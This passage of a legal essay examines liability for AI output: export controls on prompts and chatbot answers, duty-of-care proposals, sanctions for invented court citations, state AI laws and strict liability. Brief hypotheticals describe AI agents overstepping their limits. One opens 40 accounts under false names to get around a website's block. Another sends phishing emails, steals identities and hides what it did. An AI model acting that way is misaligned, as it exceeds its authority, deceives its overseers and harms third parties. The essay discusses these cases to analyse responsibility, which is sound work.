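In practice, fault and cooperation determine most of the penalty. The statute directs the agency to consider the "culpability of the violator" and any record of disclosing the violation, according to the Federal Register (2024). Under BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*, the agency can respond to an apparent violation by closing the case without action, sending a warning letter or seeking a penalty. Wilfulness and recklessness increase the penalty, while a good compliance programme and prompt corrective action reduce it. If a case is not egregious, the starting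 point for the penalty is up to the full value of the transaction, or up to half of it if the company reported the violation itself. That formula fits goods better than prompts, because there was no invoiced price when the engineer pasted in her own company's instructions.

The chipmaker GlobalFoundries benefited from this approach in 2024. It had sent 74 shipments, worth $17.1 million, to a Chinese company on BIS's Entity List, a list of organisations that can receive certain items only under licence. *Exporter penalized for shipments to restricted Chinese entity* explains that the company was a contractor chosen by one of GlobalFoundries' customers, and that a data-entry error kept the exporter's screening system from checking it. GlobalFoundries reported the shipments and paid $500,000, less than 1.5% of the $34.2 million, or twice the value of the goods, that BIS could have demanded.

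No published BIS enforcement case appears to be based on an AI tool's inadvertent disclosure. In a comparable case, the Californian equipment maker Intevac paid $115,000 in a 2014 settlement that partly concerned a Russian employee's access to drawings and other controlled files on its network. BIS also accused Intevac of acting with knowledge, because the employee kept his access after the company realised it needed a licence. The engine company will be in the same position if it finds the Brazilian colleague's answer in its logs and leaves the shared memory running.

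Once a company discovers a violation, even cleaning up can be a legal problem. The regulations forbid anyone who knows of a violation to store, use or dispose of the item involved, among other things, without permission from BIS. Read literally, this could apply to a transcript on an Irish server, so the company should contact BIS early instead of quietly deleting the transcript.

Strict liability combined with credit for disclosure gives a company a reason to look for its own mistakes, whereas a knowledge requirement can discourage it from looking. The engine company is liable whether or not it looks, and it can reduce the penalty by finding and reporting the violation first. But BIS may never discover an accidental prompt that the company doesn't report, which weakens the incentive. BIS has tried to counter this by treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as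 an aggravating factor, but that only affects companies that have looked.

### When the model supplies the information

In the examples so far, the engine company supplied the secret. Suppose instead that someone in Turkey asks a public chatbot how to cast a single-crystal turbine blade, and the model gives a detailed and correct procedure. The tool-maker runs the service from Virginia and knows nothing about the user. If the answer contains controlled technology, sending it to Turkey fits the definition of an export, and the civil rule does not require the tool-maker to know who or where the user is. Giving the same answer to a Turkish student in Boston would be a deemed export.

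The tool-maker's main defence is that most of what a model learns is already public. According to BIS, the regulations do not apply to published information, the results of fundamental research, the content of university courses listed in a catalogue, or the contents of published patents. Information generally counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, as with books in a library and pages on an open website. If the casting procedure comes from a textbook, the chatbot can repeat it to anyone, even if it explains it better than the textbook.

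There are at least three ways in which an answer might fall outside these exclusions:

- The tool-maker trained the model on users' conversations, and the model memorised the Ohio engineer's prompt.
- The training data included private technical documents under a contract that restricted their use.
- The model worked out something that nobody had published, such as a better cooling rate.

The last of these is the most difficult. If a model combines forty facts from public papers into one procedure, the exclusion probably covers the answer. If the model fills a gap with a cooling rate of its own, that number has never been published. The first user to receive it got it before anyone had made it public, and a private reply to one person is not much like a book in a library, though the tool-maker could argue that the number is available to the public because anyone can ask the chatbot for it.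 The exclusion for fundamental research doesn't clearly help either, since it is meant for research whose results people ordinarily publish.

The user is also arguably the exporter. BIS advised in 2009 that a company that only provides computing power is generally not the exporter of what its customers make with it. In 2011, it took a similar view of cloud companies whose foreign technicians look after customers' data. That reasoning supports treating the engine company as the exporter when its assistant releases technology, because the company chose the data and benefited from the answer. The reasoning is much weaker for the user in Turkey, who supplied a question but no technology. As with defamation and copyright, the tool-maker is most exposed to liability when its own model contributed the unlawful part.

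The maximum penalties could become absurdly large. Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day and one in ten million sends unpublished controlled technology to a foreign user. That makes 100 violations a day, with a combined maximum penalty of about $37 million. BIS would be very unlikely to ask for this, and it would first have to find the answers and show that they contained controlled technology. But the tool-maker would depend on the agency's restraint, because reasonable care is no defence under the civil rule. Filters for the most sensitive subjects would help reduce a penalty but could not rule one out.

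### The May 2025 guidance

BIS's best-known guidance on AI concerns chips and model training, not model output to users. On 13 May 2025, BIS published three documents that all rely on what an exporter knows.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US law, because the chips had probably been designed or made in violation of US export regulations. Using such a chip is unlawful only if the user knows of the earlier violation, but being aware of a high probability that it occurred counts as knowledge. The warning made it much harder for anyone who read it to deny that awareness.

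Another document explained that a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will use them to train a model for a Chinese customer, and that the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The third listed red flags for chip sales, such as a data centre that cannot show it has enough power and cooling for the chips it has ordered. An exporter can check a data centre's electricity supply before the sale, but it has much less chance of discovering what a model will do after training.

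On the same day, BIS said that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and would not enforce it in the meantime. That rule had added controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful unpublished models. The provision on model weights was still in the text of Part 734 in April 2026. BIS has also relaxed its policy on some chips, and in January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The House of Representatives passed a bill that month to let BIS control foreign access to restricted technology through the cloud, but neither the bill nor BIS's actions settle whether a chatbot's answer is an export.

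### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as part of a list of 40 that also covers biotechnology and solar power. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software use a model. Public comments closed on 15 November.

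According to a Chinese magazine article by 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft restricts a model's core technology if training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if the model has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's top ten. The US rule on model weights used the same threshold for operations. Technology that is already public is exempt, so an open model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro can stay available even though it ranks in the top ten. ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion parameters, doesn't qualify for the exemption because it is closed.

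Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register before exporting. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) says the ministry wants to gauge demand for such exports and prevent risks. Registration did not delay two of the best-known companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, for long. Both had completed it by 22 October for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that AI companies can continue their commercial efforts "as usual".

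Under the Chinese exemption, a Chinese tool-maker can let the user in Turkey use a restricted model through an app without exporting the model, whatever the company knows about him. Under American law, using a chatbot in Virginia from Turkey doesn't transfer the model either. The difficulty under American law is the casting procedure in the chatbot's answer, and the Chinese exemption does not clearly cover that kind of content. In a report for the state news agency Xinhua by 谢 and 黄 (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the ministry's spokesperson says only that such access falls outside the controls on *large-model* technology.

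The same spokesperson says the general test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The draft would also ban the export of methods for producing perovskite solar modules, a newer kind of solar panel. If an engineer in Shanghai pasted those methods into an assistant on a foreign server, the exemption for Chinese models would not help her. The ministry's test, as described, includes no requirement that she knew where the server was.

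## A duty of care in place of intent: Ayres and Balkin's proposal and the test of invented court citations

Under US export rules, a company that takes care can reduce its penalty but cannot avoid liability. The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose making care the test of liability itself wherever a rule now depends on a state of mind that software doesn't have. People who file court papers in the United States already have such a duty. Since 2023, many have broken it by citing cases that a chatbot invented, and the courts' response gives some evidence of how a duty of care works in practice.

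### Agents that intend nothing

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from a loophole in rules that punish only intentional wrongs. A business might escape such a rule by giving an employee's work to an AI program, which has no intentions. They compare the program to an agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, as a shop assistant acts for a shop. Like an agent, the program creates risks for other people, but it cannot be held responsible, so they argue that the people and companies that use it should be.

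Principals are already responsible for their agents in several ways. An agent's contracts bind the principal, and under a Connecticut statute two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. A principal who carelessly trains or supervises agents is liable for the harm they do. Ayres and Balkin compare this carelessness to selling a badly designed product. They add that anyone who hosts a program for others should make it reasonably safe if a reasonable person would know that it could cause harm. Replacing a person with software should never lower the standard of care. If a human adviser owes clients the highest level of care, a company that gives the same advice through a chatbot owes it too.

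The law has two ways of dealing with an intention that is missing or impossible to prove. It can ascribe the intention, treating defendants as if they had it. For example, a man who drops a brick from a bridge onto a busy road, knowing it will almost certainly hit a car, cannot escape liability by saying he only wanted to hear it land. Or the law can apply an objective standard, as in negligence, and disregard what the defendant was thinking.

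Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. They also propose that where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and deploy a program should be liable if they fail to take reasonable care. Where humans already face a stricter rule, the same rule should apply to AI.

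The presumption of intent is the weaker half of the proposal. Ayres and Balkin support it with a passage from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, but that passage is about people who *know* that a consequence is certain or substantially certain, and far more consequences are foreseeable than certain. Google can foresee that its tools will sometimes invent a crime, so the presumption would make each invented crime intentional. If Google then had to answer for its tool's intentions, it would count as a deliberate wrongdoer even if it had been very careful. The objective standard avoids this problem, and Ayres and Balkin rely on it almost entirely when they discuss defamation and copyright.

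### Whose liberty is at stake

Some mental-state requirements exist to protect people who have done nothing wrong. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had badly frightened a singer he didn't know by sending her hundreds of Facebook messages. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he was at least reckless about whether she would take the messages as threats. Otherwise people might keep quiet for fear of misjudging how their words would sound. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's AI programs have no political liberty to lose and do not censor themselves for fear of a lawsuit.

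That is true of the program, but the company behind it does fear lawsuits. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether a candidate for sheriff has ever been arrested. He has, and the local newspaper reported it. If the company risks damages whenever the chatbot gets such an answer wrong, its cheapest policy is to have the chatbot refuse all questions about arrests.

Ayres and Balkin consider listeners, whom the First Amendment also protects. They argue that the level of protection is generally the same whether a court starts from the speaker's rights or the listener's. Courts don't excuse a deliberate liar just because the audience wanted to hear the lie. This shows that listeners' rights don't protect a guilty speaker, but not that listeners lose nothing when a company holds back true answers. In *Smith v. California*, the public's loss of access to lawful books was a large part of the Court's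 reasoning.

A duty of care reduces this problem, because a company that checks its sources can answer the voter safely. How much it helps depends on whether the company can predict what a jury will consider careful. Before courts could apply this duty to a chatbot's answers about public figures, they would have to decide that the constitutional fault rules in defamation do not cover those answers.

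Tool-makers also claim speech rights of their own. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son's suicide, a Florida judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. According to *Operational Agency*, the judge distinguished software that carries out a person's expressive choice from software that people have left to make that choice.

A company that wins this argument may weaken another of its defenses. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite a decision in which a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the platform's "own expressive conduct". That made it harder for TikTok to blame the people who had uploaded the videos, and the court let part of the case against it continue despite Section 230. If a chatbot's false accusation is the company's own speech, the company can hardly attribute it to somebody else.

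### What a careful company would do

In defamation, Ayres and Balkin take the example of someone who asks a language model to list another person's crimes and receives invented ones, complete with dates. They reject the comparison with a careless reporter, because a model does not investigate sources as a reporter should. They treat it as a defectively designed product. Its designers should:

- choose training material with reasonable care;
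- build in filters that detect potentially harmful output;
- test the model thoroughly and keep updating it as new problems appear;
- warn users when an answer is especially likely to be false, or would be especially harmful if it were.

A warning would not excuse a careless design, and designers would have to anticipate that some users will try to defame people. Often one company trains the base model, another trains it further for a particular purpose, and a third offers it to the public. Each would owe a duty suited to its role.

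This list would have helped Mark Walters, who lost his lawsuit against OpenAI partly because he offered no evidence of what the company should have done differently. His lawyers could have gone through the list with an expert and asked which steps OpenAI had skipped.

Ayres and Balkin would keep ordinary defamation law for people who publish a chatbot's answers, with two additions. Designing a prompt to produce damaging material about a public figure, whether or not the material is true, would count as actual malice. Users would also have to take reasonable steps to check an answer before spreading it, because they should know that a model asked for damaging material may make some up. Ayres and Balkin expect this duty to relax once some models invent things so rarely that users can reasonably rely on them.

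The rule on prompts needs narrow limits. A reporter who asks for every accusation made against a governor is also looking for damaging material, but she may intend to check each accusation. No one can tell from her prompt whether she cares about the truth.

### Fair use with conditions

For copyright, Ayres and Balkin first consider licensing. AI companies could pay a collective organisation like those that license songs to radio stations. But the training data includes work by many small authors, some of whom nobody can trace. Large copyright owners might also refuse to license their works to companies whose AI could produce an endless supply of competing ones.

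They therefore propose a condition on fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts normally apply it by comparing one new work with one original, which is impractical for a tool that can produce unlimited new works. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce copying overall. These could include filtering outputs that closely match the training data, filtering prompts that contain protected works, and removing material when its owner complains. They point to an option in GitHub Copilot that blocks suggestions matching public code, and to YouTube's system for recognising protected videos. A company that took sufficient steps would have a safe harbour, even if its tool still produced some copies.

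A filter that checks only for exact matches would miss near-verbatim copies like those of *The Great Gatsby*.

Because liability for direct infringement is strict, the proposal is more lenient than existing law here. The poet whose eight lines appeared in a garden centre's newsletter could recover nothing from the tool-maker if it had a good filter that happened to miss his poem. He could still sue the freelancer who published the lines, although she had no filter and no access to the training data. Unless the safe harbour also covered users like her, it would protect only the tool-maker, which was better able to prevent the copying.

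### Reasonable at what date, and who has to prove it?

AI tools change so quickly that a precaution can go from impossible to routine within a year. Courts have dealt with new technology before. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. An appeals court held the tugs' owners liable, even though tugs did not generally carry such radios at the time, because a set was cheap and the tugs would have taken shelter if they had received the forecast.

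It is fairest to judge a chatbot as of the day it gave the answer. A carmaker's design is largely fixed once the car leaves the factory, but a company can change its chatbot at any time, which is why Ayres and Balkin include a duty to keep updating. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove earlier negligence. Under that rule, Wolf River could not use a better model from 2026 to prove that Google was negligent in 2024, but it could point to what rival tools were doing in 2024.

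A newer model can be less accurate than an older one. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts, in which researchers looked up more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1, which is now an old model, invented 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant step back. When this happens, a plaintiff can use the company's own earlier model as evidence that a safer design was feasible. The company may answer that the new model is more useful in other ways, and a jury would have to weigh that usefulness against the added errors.

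Judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*. A person is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a lawyer drafts a brief with 20 citations, it would cost $300 of her time to look them all up, and each invented case would cost other people $2,000. At GPT-5.1's error rate, the brief would contain 1.3 invented cases on average, for an expected loss of about $2,600, so she should obviously check. If the tool invented only one citation in 1,000, the expected loss would be $40, and the formula would no longer require her to spend $300. With these numbers, the duty to check disappears once the error rate falls below 0.75%.

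The burden of proof can matter as much as the standard. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove carelessness, but the company holds the evidence about filters, tests and costs. Fair use is a defence, so in a copyright case the tool-maker would have to prove that it took reasonable steps. Ayres and Balkin's approach would thus give a poet whose work was copied an easier case than a business defamed by a chatbot, and they offer no reason for the difference. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw an inference against a company that controls a system but cannot explain what the system did. A narrower version would suit defamation cases. Once a victim shows that a tool made an accusation that its cited source doesn't contain, the company could be required to show what it had done to prevent such errors.

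### Reading intent from the design

Other scholars would keep mental-state requirements and look for the missing intent in the system itself. *Operational Agency* gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user requested nothing unlawful, the developer sells a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the software. The paper would have courts examine three features of the system as evidence about the people behind it:

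- **Its goals**, as evidence of intent. If a developer rewarded a system for getting round copyright protection, this points to an intent to infringe. An instruction to maximise user engagement "at all costs" points to recklessness or negligence if it leads to harm.
- **Its predictions**, as evidence of foresight. If the logs show that the system had identified protected websites as the quickest source, the developer can't call the copying unforeseeable.
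- **Its safeguards**, as evidence of care, measured with Hand's formula.

The court would then draw a graph of how the developer, the deployer, the user and the software each contributed to the harm, and divide responsibility among the humans.

The logs are the most useful of these. A company that ignored its own software's warnings deserves little sympathy, although companies could keep fewer logs if the logs could be used against them. The paper goes too far when it adds "embedded knowledge", meaning what a model has absorbed from its training data. It says that a developer who trains a model on data reflecting known risks cannot later claim not to know of them. Large models train on much of the public web, so developers would be treated as knowing almost everything. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court refused to treat the *New York Times* as knowing what was in its own files. Examining the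 safeguards amounts to a negligence test, so the victim of an inadvertent violation would usually rely on much the same standard that Ayres and Balkin propose.

Gervais and Nay defend intent by arguing that legal intent has never simply described what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. If courts can attribute intent to a man who says he was joking, or to a corporation, they can also treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the humans behind it responsible. Gervais and Nay would consider how independently the system acts, whether it persists despite obstacles, whether its design encourages trust, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is.

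They accuse Ayres and Balkin of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI cannot have intentions because it has no mind. The accusation is unfair, since half of Ayres and Balkin's proposal is to ascribe intentions to AI.

Gervais and Nay tested an AI agent's persistence by asking it to build a small web service and then sabotaging its work with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent kept changing its methods, sometimes switching to another programming language, but it never pursued a different goal. Criminal courts treat similar persistence in people as evidence of purpose.

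The experiment is relevant to agents that break rules to complete a task. Suppose a travel company tells an agent to collect a rival's hotel prices. The rival's website blocks the agent, so it opens 40 accounts under false names. Nobody at the company asked for this, but it is hard to call opening that many accounts an accident. An invented crime is different because Google's tool was not pursuing a goal of accusing Jimmy Keene of murder, and it overcame no obstacles to do so. Three of the five factors (trust, opacity and setting) would count against Google, but they are reasons to hold a company liable whatever its software was aiming at.

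Design evidence is therefore most useful when a claimant wants to punish, such as by seeking the higher copyright damages for wilful infringement. When a claimant wants compensation for an accident, it is simpler to ask whether the company took care than to describe the accident as intentional. Gervais and Nay accept that proving even carelessness may be unrealistic for opaque systems. In criminal law, they would focus on people who recklessly expose others to serious danger.

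### Lawyers' duty to check

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is an example of a duty of care replacing a mental-state requirement. Before 1983, federal courts generally punished lawyers for baseless filings only if they had acted in bad faith. Since then, anyone who signs or files a court paper has had to make an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" and certify that the paper's legal arguments have a proper basis.

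Honest belief in a false claim is not enough to avoid court sanctions. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), a publisher accused a rival of copying its trade directory and listed ten entries in which it said it had planted mistakes. After an hour of phone calls, the judge's clerk found that nine of the ten contained no mistake. The Supreme Court upheld sanctions against the publisher and confirmed that the standard is objective.

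The 1983 rule also produced much litigation about whether lawyers had been careful enough. In 1993, the rule-makers made sanctions optional and gave lawyers 21 days to withdraw a paper after an opponent challenged it. A general duty of care for AI tools could lead to similar disputes, with much more money at stake.

The best-known case about invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata had sued the airline, saying a serving cart hit his knee during a flight. His lawyers used ChatGPT because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When Avianca and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and supplied what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

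In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that the brief broke Rule 11 because "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Castel nevertheless found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. The federal appeals court for New York requires that finding when, as here, the judge raises the question of sanctions himself and the lawyers have no 21-day period to withdraw the brief. He based it on their "acts of conscious avoidance" and their misleading statements to the court. The leading ruling on the duty to check AI output thus depends partly on something close to wilful blindness. The federal appeals court in Boston does not require bad faith, so a judge there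 can punish serious carelessness alone.

A more recent case shows the advantage of an objective duty. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, in which a lawyer had cited two cases that did not exist. She admitted she hadn't checked enough but said she had not used generative AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court never determined where the citations came from. It didn't need to, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. The court removed the citations and the related arguments and referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

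Courts also treat this duty as more fixed than it would be under Hand's formula. A lawyer cannot defend citing a fake case by showing that her tool is right 99.9% of the time. The duty is easy to understand and does not change with each new model. Specific duties like this could also help tool-makers, because a rule requiring them to check any accusation of crime against the page cited for it would be much more predictable than a general duty to be reasonable.

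### How courts punish the failures

Sanctions vary widely, and how people behave after someone notices the error often matters a lot. Coale (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*, describes a $2,500 fine for a lawyer who filed invented citations and then gave the court evasive answers. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred another lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered the fake citations. That payment compensated the people who had spent time on the problem, which a small fine cannot do.

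Courts often treat people who represent themselves more leniently than lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases in a year. Six involved people without lawyers, none of whom received a big fine. This fits a duty that depends on the circumstances, because a tenant fighting an eviction may not know where to look up a case.

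Precautions can also protect an employer. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee filed quotations that did not exist, then "corrected" them by deleting the quotation marks and leaving the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalize the firm. Because the firm's policy and training did not prevent this, a court that gives AI companies credit for their policies should ask for evidence that the policies work.

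### What the count can show

Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, started his database in 2025. It held 129 cases around May of that year, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 in mid-May 2026. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) puts the total at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that it has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

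The number of new cases has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools. If he is right, tool-makers have done more to reduce new cases by improving their products than the threat of sanctions against users has, which would support Ayres and Balkin's emphasis on design.

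Some of the decline is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. If the quarterly figures go by date of decision and cases were spread evenly within each quarter, courts had decided about 1,630 of these cases by mid-May. The database listed only 1,455 at the time, so it seems to have added about 175 later. The figures for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

A rise or fall in the number of invented citations that courts notice doesn't show how well the duty works unless we also know how many filings used AI. Suppose people file 100,000 AI-assisted papers in one year, 200 of them contain invented cases, and courts notice 50. The next year they file a million, 500 contain invented cases, and courts notice 250. Courts have noticed five times as many, although the share of papers with invented cases has fallen by three quarters. AI use has been growing. Hicks cites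 a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, counts about 955 documented incidents among roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023, or one in 42,000. This is not the rate at which AI use leads to such errors, because the 40 million cases include all those in which nobody used AI, and errors that nobody caught are missing from the 955.

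The number of incidents is uncertain too. Charlotin mainly includes cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts both suspected and confirmed cases. Another tracker listed *State v. Smith* as an AI failure, even though the court made no such finding.

Scientists have a better measure of invented citations, one that does not depend on a reader complaining. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, which produced a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Researchers could audit court filings the same way by looking up every citation in a random sample, and then compare courts that punish heavily with courts that don't.

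Even that would miss a less obvious error. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that AI tools can cite real cases for points that are not in them. A lawyer who only checks that a case exists will not notice the error. Courts tend to recognise such misstatements as a type of hallucination, alongside fake cases and fake quotations, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

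Citations are also an unusually favourable test for a duty of care, because a trained lawyer can look up a case in minutes and catch an error before it does harm. Wolf River's customers had neither the training nor any reason to think they should check.

### Texas and California

Two state laws that took effect on 1 January 2026 treat intent differently. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act bans certain uses of AI, but several of the bans depend on what the developer or deployer intended. California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense in a civil lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

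Suppose a landlord's screening tool rejects Black applicants far more often than white applicants with the same income and rental history. The tool learned this pattern from old records, and nobody intended it.

| | Texas AI act | California AB 316 |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Bans developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Removes one defence from existing civil claims |
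| State of mind | **Intent**, for these bans | Whatever the existing claim requires |
| Who can use it | The state attorney general | Anyone with a civil claim |
| The landlord | Not liable under the act without proof of intent | Cannot blame the tool's autonomy |

Under the express terms of the Texas act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for a protected group, does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it could not, plus daily penalties if the violation continues. Rejected applicants in Texas may still have a claim under federal housing law, which the Supreme Court has held covers disparate impact.

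The act also contains an element of care. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing or substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks. This rewards companies for looking for violations, but it adds little protection for a company that never intended to discriminate, because that company has not violated the ban in the first place.

AB 316 bars the argument that Air Canada made when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity. It fits Ayres and Balkin's view that people must answer for the programs they use, but it does not adopt their standard of care. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another person. Courts may find it hard to distinguish these arguments from the one AB 316 bars, since "nobody could have predicted what the tool would do" is close to "the tool did it by itself".

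AB 316 does not remove the need to prove a state of mind, either. A senator who sues in California over a chatbot's false accusation must still prove actual malice. The company cannot use the chatbot's autonomy as a defense, but it can still argue that none of its employees knew the accusation was false.

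## Strict liability for what an AI system does

Two kinds of reform would go further than California's AB 316 and make a company liable regardless of what its staff knew or how careful they were. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its AI system causes. Under vicarious liability, it pays only if the system did something that would be wrongful if a person did it, much as an employer pays for an employee's wrongs.

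Suppose a credit agency's AI tool reports that a plumber is bankrupt. The official register wrongly lists him as bankrupt because a clerk confused him with another man, so a careful human researcher would have made the same report. The agency would have to compensate the plumber under strict liability but not under vicarious liability.

### Software as an employee

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) compares an AI system to an employee who has no money. Suing either is pointless, so the victim sues the employer, who can guard against accidents, insure against them and decide how much to use the system. Lior borrows Jack Balkin's example of the golem of Jewish legend, a clay servant whose rabbi is responsible for the damage it does.

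The law professor Mihailis Diamantis suggested in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. Google plainly employs its AI Overviews by this test. A plumber who puts someone else's chatbot on his website is a harder case, because he benefits from it but controls very little of what it writes.

Huberman (2021) argues in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* that deployers should be liable. He thinks negligence fits self-learning machines badly because it requires that someone created a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. If nobody did, the law treats the harm like storm damage, and the victim bears the loss. He also doubts that such machines belong with explosives and wild animals, which are already subject to strict liability, because a self-driving car may well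 be safer than the driver it replaces.

Vicarious liability raises a separate difficulty, because an employer is liable for an employee's act only if the act was a wrong. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist despite driving carefully, neither the driver nor the employer is liable. This requirement causes little trouble for AI in negligence cases, because a court can compare a robot's driving with a careful person's without considering intent or knowledge.

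Strict liability for what an AI system does doesn't remove the need to prove a mental state when the wrong requires one. If a Google employee had honestly confused Jimmy Keene with a murderer, Keene could not have won against the employee, or against Google for what the employee did. Replacing the employee with Gemini doesn't help him unless a court can find that Gemini itself acted with actual malice.

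Huberman proposes an "intentional stance" towards machines, which means treating them as if they had beliefs and goals. This is natural for some AI agents. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done, so even a careful user could not have detected it. If a person did this, anyone would conclude that they meant to deceive. It is much less clear what a court would gain by asking whether Gemini doubted its own sentence about Keene, when the same prompt a minute later might have produced a different sentence.

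These rules don't make the software itself liable. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are "mere tools". They still conclude that liability must ultimately rest with a person or a company.

### Care and activity

Strict liability applies whether or not anyone did something wrong. The main economic argument for it comes from Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A driver affects the number of accidents by how carefully she drives and how many miles she drives. Negligence rules regulate how carefully she drives but hardly ever how many miles.

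Weil expects courts to ask whether AI companies followed established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build the system at all. He compares this to a case in which an SUV hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have been enough.

Shavell's point takes only a little algebra. Suppose a company uses an AI tool *s* times a year, which is worth B(s) in total. Proper care costs *c* per use, and even with proper care each use causes expected harm *h*. The best amount of use for everyone together is the one that makes this as large as possible:

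B(s) − cs − hs

A strictly liable company pays for both care and harm, so its profit is the same expression. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it maximises B(s) − cs instead and uses the tool too much.

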